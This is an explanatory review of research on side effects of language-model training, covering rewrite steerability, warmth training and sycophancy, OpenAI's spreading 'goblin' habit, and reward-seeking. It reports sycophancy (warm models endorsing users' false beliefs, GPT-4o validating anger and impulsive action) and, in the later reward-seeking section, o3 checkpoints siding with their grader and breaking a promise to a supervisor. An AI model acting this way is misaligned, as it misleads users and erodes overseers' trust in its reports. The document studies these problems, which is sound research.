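Another approach is to study only properties that a formula can measure. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) does this for requests to rewrite a text. It measures length, reading difficulty, formality and variety of vocabulary, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is a move from the original text, z₀, to a target, z*. The model's rewrite is at another point, ẑ.

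The steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ, and it has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the line of the request, divided by the distance the user asked for. The side-effect score is the error at right angles to that line, divided by the distance the text moved.

For example, a user wants to lengthen a text from about 360 words to about 940 while keeping its reading level just under US grade 6. The model returns about 790 words at nearly grade 9. On Chang and colleagues' scale, length should rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and reading difficulty should stay at 0.3, but length rises only to 0.5 and difficulty rises to 0.6.

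- Steering error: √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32
- Miscalibration: 0.1/0.4 = 0.25
- Side effects: 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71

The model made three quarters of the requested change, but it changed the reading level as much as the length. In the main test, the lowest median side-effect score for any model writing a single rewrite was about the same, at 0.718. However, each request in that test named three of the four properties, and getting the balance between those three wrong also counted as a side effect, so the score overstates how much models changed the fourth.

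Larger models were better at making the right amount of change but had nearly as many side effects. Some combinations of changes were also harder for them than others. Difficult texts are often formal but don't have to be. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions.

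Chang and colleagues also compared a small AI judge, Llama 3.1 8B, with their formulas. When asked which of two texts was more verbose, it agreed with the word count 84% of the time. On the other three properties, it agreed with the formulas between 67% and 73% of the time. The judge in the style-word study is about the same size, and there is no formula for expertise to check its answers against. Random mistakes would pull the win rates towards 50% and hide side effects, while a consistent preference for longer texts could make side effects appear where there are none.

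### Which remedies worked

Chang and colleagues told the model to change nothing else, even where obeying might make the text awkward, but the side effects remained severe. Removing this instruction tended to make the requested change more accurate. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported a similar observation about Claude Code, that long lists of things not to do can make the newest models' results worse.

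Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites, but it rarely did, and each doubling of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. The same method could show whether a model can write replies that are both concise and expert.

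Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on a simpler task, changing either reading difficulty or formality without changing the other. The table gives average scores, and lower is better.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
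| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The untrained model had few side effects partly because it changed little. It returned 13% of the texts unaltered, and an unaltered text has a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects. Training the model to reduce the full steering error made the requested change much more accurate and left the side-effect score about the same. When the reward covered only the requested change, side effects more than doubled. Developers who reward only the intended behaviour risk the same result. Rewarding only the absence of side effects nearly eliminated them, but the model did worse on the requested change than if it had left the texts alone.

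Chang and colleagues also report that training made it easier to control difficulty and formality independently. Before training, side effects were worse when the two had to move in opposite directions, and afterwards this gap almost disappeared. But most of the gap closed because side effects on the other requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on opposite-direction requests fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

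Some individual rewrites do show how a model can separate the properties. The reading-difficulty formula is

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Chang and colleagues describe a request to make a text more formal but easier to read. The untrained model used longer words, raising the average from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which added about 7 grades to the reading level. The trained model raised the average to only 1.4 syllables, which added about 3.5 grades, and offset this by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which removed about 3.9. Both models raised the formality score partly by using more nouns. The score depends on parts of speech, so the longer words made the text harder to read without raising the score.

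Readability formulas can mislead too. In another case, the trained model had to make a text less formal without changing its reading level. It added slang and so much filler that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The text's score on the formula rose by almost three grades, though many readers would probably not have found it harder to read.

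## Training for warmth and its effect on accuracy

A company that wants its chatbot to be warm in every conversation can train the model to be warm instead of asking for warmth in a prompt. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained this way made more factual errors, especially when users said something false and, in some models, when users said they were sad.

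The three Oxford researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, from a public collection. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to be warmer without changing its meaning or facts. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely a reply was to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

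Before and after the training, each model answered 500 questions on each of three subjects (trivia, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 on disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, agreeing with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time. In an example from the study's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), an original model said yes when asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, but its warm version replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there".

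### How many more errors

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and tests. This was large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the test.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

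When the user stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. In the same analysis, the gap without a false belief was 7.6 points, so stating one added about 3.4. The 3.4-point increase is the better measure of how much the training increased sycophancy, because it leaves out questions the warm models would have got wrong whatever the user believed.

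None of these averages matches the 10-to-30-point rise in errors given in the abstract. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists each model's results in 18 situations, averaged over the four tests. The table shows the rise in errors, in percentage points, for four of those situations.

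| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Only about a third of the results reach 10 points, and most of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse combinations of model and situation, not a typical effect. Sadness widened the gap in three of the five models and narrowed it in the other two.

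GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models, and its error rate rose by roughly 2 to 8 percentage points. But it made few errors to begin with, so a rise from 8.2% to 12.2% on plain questions meant about 50% more errors. The press release presents percentage-point increases as relative ones when it says that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". Relative to each test's original error rate, the average increase was about 60%.

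### What the controls rule out

To check whether the training had damaged the models in general, Ibrahim and colleagues gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most scores hardly changed, but on MMLU Llama-8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% and GPT-4o lost about two points. General damage therefore can't explain most of the errors. But a multiple-choice answer leaves no room for reassurance or hedging, so MMLU may miss problems that appear in conversation.

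Weaker safety training could also make a model more willing to repeat conspiracy theories, but no model's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, changed by more than two points. On medical questions, however, the number of Llama-70B's answers containing phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" or "as an AI", fell from 633 in 14,000 before warmth training to 50 after. The number fell similarly for Llama-8B. Ibrahim and colleagues left these answers out of the error rates, so the warm models' rates include some questions that the originals had declined. If those questions were hard, they could account for a few points of the increase in these two models' medical error rates.

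The warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. The regression linked a 100-character drop in length to a 0.32-point rise in the error rate, so the 143-character difference explains about half a point. After adjusting for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 percentage points higher.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have the same effect. They trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on "cold" versions of the same answers, which were direct, concise and unemotional. These models did about as well as the originals, or better. When a sad user stated a false belief, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 27.5 points after warm training and by 0.2 points after cold training. Both versions of Qwen-32B were trained on the same conversations with the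 same settings, so the difference must come from how the answers were rewritten.

The last check made models warm with a system prompt instead of training, and the effect was weaker and less consistent. In the 2025 version of the study, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, while Llama-70B's rose by 4.4 and 0.5. So warmth can reduce accuracy even when the weights stay the same, but it doesn't always.

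### Warm answers compared with ordinary ones

The results of training on cold answers show that the style of the rewriting matters, but not that warmth itself lowers accuracy. A concise, factual style may suit factual tests, and Llama-70B improved by 7 points on plain questions after cold training. Training the same model on the original answers would give a neutral comparison.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, made that comparison with three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained each model on either the ordinary answers or warm versions of them. On trivia, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on ordinary answers and 5.9 points after warm ones. Most of these tests had about 500 questions,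 so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues argue that the damage comes mainly from a mismatch between training conversations, which have many turns, and tests, which ask a single question. One of the warm answers from the Oxford study seems to fit this explanation. Mistral-Small answered a trivia question by apologising for an "earlier" mix-up, although the conversation had just begun.

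Their experiment still differs from the Oxford one in ways that could affect the results. They used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage. Two of the three tests were multiple-choice, and the trivia test accepted only exact matches, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. Neither team trained separate copies of one model on ordinary, warm and cold answers and compared all three.

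Mismatched data explains the results for sad users less well. Shi and colleagues didn't test the models trained on these conversations with emotional questions. In the Oxford study, the cold models were trained on the same conversations and didn't become less accurate when users were sad. The new comparison therefore casts doubt on how much of the average 7.43-point rise is due to warmth, but it casts less doubt on the large losses in Qwen-32B.

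### Why a warm model might agree more

Part of the link between warmth and accuracy may come from how the study defines warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues count validating language as a sign of warmth, and their rewriting instructions included reassuring users and acknowledging and validating their feelings. A reply can validate a sad user's feelings and still say that the Earth is round, but a model trained on thousands of validating replies may learn to validate users' claims as well as their feelings. Training on friendly, informal answers that contain no validation would help show how much this matters.

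The rewriting may also have changed some facts. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 warm answers with the originals by hand. If 6% of the rewrites (about 220 answers) had softened a correction or changed a fact, a sample of 50 would still have had roughly a 5% chance of containing none.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two deeper causes. One is that warmth and tact occur together in human writing, so a model that learns to write like a close friend may also learn to avoid contradicting people. The Ducky experiment showed that training documents can create this kind of link, but nobody has shown that ordinary text creates one for warmth.

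The other is that people reward agreement when they rate answers. A review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched the user's stated view often got higher ratings. If preference training has already taught a model to associate friendliness with agreement, later training for friendliness could strengthen both.

But much of the sycophancy seems to appear before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training, using three tests of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Human raters may still be partly responsible, because other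 models wrote many of the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning, and those models had probably been through preference training themselves.

The same experiments show that sycophancy is more than one behaviour. Between pretraining and the final version, one model, SmolLM3, became less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user pushed back (from 65.9% to 42.6%) but more likely to side with the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy (from 71.4% to 91.7%). *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes factual from opinion sycophancy. A developer who makes a model warmer would need to test both, since a model can agree with a user's politics and still correct a wrong date.

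### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, a year before the Nature paper. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, the company had changed ChatGPT's default personality to make it "feel more intuitive and effective". Instead, the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

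In its later account, OpenAI said that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version.

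Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but the company now says this was the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for this problem because it measured the same sort of approval as the thumbs-up clicks in the new training reward. A more sycophantic model could do well on both. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, that point to the same difficulty. Validation from a chatbot changed how people judged their own responsibility and how willing they were to repair a relationship, yet users preferred it.

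It's hard to tell from the episode whether warmth causes sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. The new reward could also have caused both the friendlier tone and the sycophancy. The Oxford study isolates the change in style much better, but its training was simpler than what large companies use. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

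### Attempts to make models warm and accurate

Some ways of making a model warm reduce its accuracy less than others. Shi and colleagues tested several system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8B. The "close friend" prompt, taken from the Oxford study, calls for an informal, intimate style. The "very empathetic" prompt makes emotional connection the highest priority without instructing the model to talk like a friend. The "accuracy first" prompt allows warmth only where it doesn't interfere with correct answers. The table shows empathy on counselling questions, as rated by GPT-4o from 1 to 5, and the percentage of correct answers in the other columns.

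| Model and prompt | Empathy | Misconceptions | Trivia | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, plain | 3.47 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama-8B, close friend | 4.67 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-8B, very empathetic | 4.69 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-8B, accuracy first | 3.78 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 3.67 | 82.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, close friend | 4.34 | 80.9 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
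| GPT-4o-mini, very empathetic | 4.73 | 81.1 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 3.79 | 85.3 | 73.0 | 76.6 |

On Llama-8B, the close friend and very empathetic prompts produced almost the same empathy, but accuracy on misconceptions fell 16 points with the first and about 7 with the second. On GPT-4o-mini, the very empathetic prompt produced more empathy than the close friend prompt and reduced accuracy very little. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from the style of a close friend, perhaps its informality, rather than from empathy itself. However, these questions didn't include false beliefs, so accuracy with the very empathetic prompt might still be poor when a user is wrong.

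The accuracy-first prompt avoided nearly all the losses, but it gave only about a quarter of the close-friend prompt's gain in empathy on Llama-8B, and less on GPT-4o-mini. It also left most opinion sycophancy in place. Llama-8B still chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 77% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 89%.

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the three small models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version of the examples, all the answers were warm. In the other, called adaptive, the answers were warm in emotional conversations, direct in mathematics, professional in medicine and firm where a user might expect agreement. Llama-8B kept its accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine after training on the all-warm version. But its empathy score rose by only 0.14, compared with 0.81 after the earlier warm training, so this result doesn't show that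 accuracy would have held up with a large gain in warmth.

The experiment also gives some evidence against the claim in the paper's title. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions scored 27%, 22% and 55%, and the adaptive versions scored 42%, 51% and 62%. Both versions were trained on the same user messages, so the difference comes from the answers in the training data. The adaptive answers included firm replies to users who wanted agreement, which may have taught the models to disagree as well as to change their tone.

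Rewarding empathy directly seems riskier. When Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model more empathetic, it became worse at recalling facts and less honest, though this was a single training run.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on replies that are warm but disagree, like those a skilled therapist might give. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something close to this with four small models. They rewrote the users' messages to be more sceptical and confrontational, and paired them with answers that stayed warm and calmed the user down. The trained models were warmer than the originals and less likely to help with harmful requests. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer, but not warmer.

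Cheung and Yang's method gives the model many examples of resisting pressure in a friendly tone. If the problem arises because people tend to combine warmth with agreement, these examples should weaken the link between the two. But they tested factual knowledge only with MMLU, where scores fell slightly, and didn't test whether their models would correct a user's false belief.

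## A rewarded verbal habit that spread through OpenAI's models

The warmth experiments trained models to write in one style in every conversation, but a company may want a style to appear only when a user chooses it. ChatGPT used to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward that applied only to that setting. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures, and the models started using them in other settings too. The habit did little harm and is easier to study than warmth because anyone can count how often a word appears.

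### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

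After GPT-5.4 came out, staff and users noticed even more creatures, and a second analysis linked them to the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response is

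(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) = 26.68 ÷ 0.3415 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. This ratio doesn't measure the effect of the reward, because the prompt alone would make the model more playful, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask about fantasy games more often.

OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creatures. Differences in topic can't explain this, since the tasks were the same. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that. OpenAI could test this by replacing each goblin with an ordinary image and scoring the answer again, much as researchers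 rewrote answers to separate length from content.

### Mentions without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training with and without that prompt. The words were much rarer without it, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. As an invented example, a rise from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt would go with a rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

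OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, given what the audit found about the reward, but something else in the training could have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers sometimes reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. If the reward makes the model mention goblins more often in those answers, the next round of fine-tuning teaches it to mention them more still, and its new answers may also become training data.

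A small share of Nerdy answers in a fine-tuning set could have a large effect this way. Suppose goblins appear in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of ordinary ones, and Nerdy answers make up 5% of a fine-tuning set that doesn't include the Nerdy prompt. Goblins then appear in 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.02% = 0.119% of the examples, about six times the ordinary rate.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were justified. The material for such a loop therefore existed. It is still unclear how much of the spread came from reused data and how much happened directly during reinforcement learning.

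### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers dropped. Based on the figures above, mentions would have fallen by only about 66% if former Nerdy users had started getting answers like everyone else's. The rest would still have appeared in ordinary answers.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

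OpenAI's staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool, and added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

Filtering by word removes legitimate mentions of frogs too, and it misses any creature that isn't on the list. It would also be hard to apply to a habit such as overfamiliarity, which isn't tied to any single word.

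### How a habit can rise without a reward of its own

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing this sort of change. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words.

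A trait can spread by selection if high-scoring answers tend to contain it. The table gives an invented example in which the reward depends only on whether an answer is playful. One training step multiplies the probability of each playful answer by 1.2 and that of each plain answer by 0.8.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with a goblin | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |
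| Playful, no goblin | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Plain, with a goblin | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Plain, no goblin | 48% | 0.8 | 38.4% |

The share of answers that mention a goblin rises from 12% to 13.6%, although the reward doesn't depend on goblins. If goblins had been equally common in playful and plain answers, the share wouldn't have changed.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. They show that it follows the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. For a trait that one can read off the text, the equation is

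ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is its score in a given answer (1 with a goblin, 0 without) and ω is the multiplier. In the example, the covariance is the average of ω × s, which is 0.136, minus the product of the averages of ω and s, which is 1 × 0.12. That gives 0.016, the same as the rise in the table.

If goblins spread only because playful answers are rewarded, their share stops rising once every answer is playful, at 20% (10 out of every 50). If the reward model also gives goblins a bonus of their own, the share can keep rising. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to creature metaphors, which sounds more like a bonus, but its audit fits either explanation.

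Soubki and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Sycophancy can therefore grow even when the reward contains no human approval, such as the thumbs-up clicks used for GPT-4o. But following suggestions was a shortcut to correct answers in training, whereas mentioning a goblin doesn't make an answer more correct.

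The equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured, but this is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because the equation is true by definition. Researchers calculate ω by comparing the model before and after a training step, so they can use the equation to split a change that has already happened into parts, but not to predict the next change from the reward alone.

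### From one condition to another

Selection explains why goblins would become more common under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they also became more common under other prompts, where the Nerdy reward never applied. That spread was possible because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

A toy model called *Physics of RL* includes this effect explicitly. In the model, when a pattern becomes more common in one training task, it also becomes more common in others, and the increase should be larger when the tasks are similar.

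Suppose training changes the log-odds of using a goblin, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. Adding 1.39 to the log-odds raises a probability of 1% to about 3.9%. If the whole change transfers to ordinary prompts, a probability of 0.01% there becomes 0.04%, so both rates roughly quadruple. If only half transfers, the ordinary rate doubles. The nearly equal rises that OpenAI saw would then mean that almost all of the change transferred. This account fits the case well, but OpenAI compared only two conditions and wasn't testing it.

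Training might also fail to confine the habit to the Nerdy prompt because a model that mentions goblins everywhere gets the same Nerdy reward as one that mentions them only under that prompt. Unless another part of training discourages goblins in ordinary answers, nothing favours the narrower habit. A developer who wanted to keep the style under the Nerdy prompt could try adding ordinary prompts to the training and penalising the style there.

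Transfer can affect much more than the use of a single word. For example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its general behaviour. Transfer can also be useful if the rewarded trait is a good one, such as truthfulness.

### Learning to side with the grader

*Physics of RL* is mainly about a broader habit, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards, and acts on that. This habit could help on many tasks, so training on each one may reinforce it on all the others.

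For example, suppose each task strengthens a habit by one unit on that task and by 0.1 on every other task where it helps. A habit that helps on all of 10 tasks gains 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 units on each, and with 100 tasks it gains 10.9. A trick that works on only one task gains 1 unit in both cases. More varied training would therefore favour the general habit. In the toy model, this prediction depends on two assumptions, that reward-seeking helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that transfers simply add up.

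*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training. The paper studies four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different points in a training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

A model that wants to help users and one that wants to please its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. They then measured

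grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used three style choices and set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

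Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

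The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents. The big change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep the promise far more often. A developer who saw only that improvement might think the model had become honest, but it could start lying again if it came to expect the grader to reward something else.

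The method can detect deliberate training of this kind. When another group trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The method was less successful with a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because that training hadn't worked well enough.

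The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 experiment also followed a single training run and did not compare varied training with narrow training, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety.

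The rise of goblins in ordinary answers looks more like a verbal habit that the model never learned to limit to one setting than like reward-seeking. If the model had been mentioning goblins to earn reward, it would probably have kept them to the Nerdy prompt, where they were rewarded.

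## How features that share dimensions interfere

The goblin habit could spread because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. Features also share the model's activations. A feature is a property the model represents, such as an angry tone, a mention of a particular city or the fact that a sentence is a question. A layer with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 feature directions at right angles to each other, and ordinary text probably has many more properties worth representing. The model fits in the rest by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. Changing the activations along one feature's direction therefore also changes how strongly the overlapping features are represented.

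### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a tiny network to find out when this happens. Its input, x, is a list of invented features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, h, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

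Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction. The term b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features the researchers marked as important.

How a network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. As features become rarer, it first puts pairs of them in opposite directions and then uses other arrangements. If all five are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, the network keeps all of them, arranged as a pentagon.

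Two features can share a single dimension with little interference if each is rarely active. The network can store the first as +1 and the second as −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the readings are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. When each feature is independently active half the time, both are active in a third of the cases where at least one is. When each is active 5% of the time, that falls to 2.6%.

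The network needs the ReLU to do this. Without it, the second reading in the first case would be −0.8 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues explain that a network without a ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" says that it is very unclear how much of its findings apply to real models. The researchers invented the features, so they could check how the network represented each one, but nobody has a full list of the features in a language model.

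### What one push does to the other features

Suppose a network stores three features as directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two is the cosine of the angle between them, −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. If those two are inactive, their readings fall below zero and the ReLU sets them back to zero. If one of them is active at 0.8, its reading falls to 0.3.

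Lowering an inactive feature by 1 raises the other two by 0.5, and the ReLU lets positive numbers through. The network then behaves as if two absent features were present. It did not learn to prevent this, because the features in its training data were never negative. A developer who steers against one behaviour could therefore switch on an unrelated one.

Overlaps are much smaller in a large model. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the overlap can be positive or negative. For 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a push of 1 along one feature's direction moves almost every unrelated feature slightly.

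Whether this matters depends on how strong the push is, because a network can filter out small disturbances. In the toy network, a negative b cancels weak readings. The table shows a case with 100,000 inactive features in random directions and a network that filters out any reading below 0.1 (both numbers are invented).

| Strength of the push | Unrelated features raised above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
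| 2 | about 70 |
| 5 | about 10,000 |
| 10 | about 26,000 |

Side effects can therefore be absent at low strength and widespread at a few times that strength. Real features do not point in random directions, and training probably spaces them better than chance would, so side effects in a real model might begin only at a higher strength.

Removing a direction, as Fein and colleagues did with verbosity in reward models, interferes less with other features. In the plane, it reduces the reading of each of the other two features by a quarter, since 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Removing a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically reduces a feature's reading by about one part in 4,096.

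### Overlap that comes from meaning

Accidental overlap between features shrinks as models gain dimensions. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 16,384 would halve the typical overlap, from 1/64 to 1/128. Researchers can estimate the effects of this overlap by steering a model along random directions.

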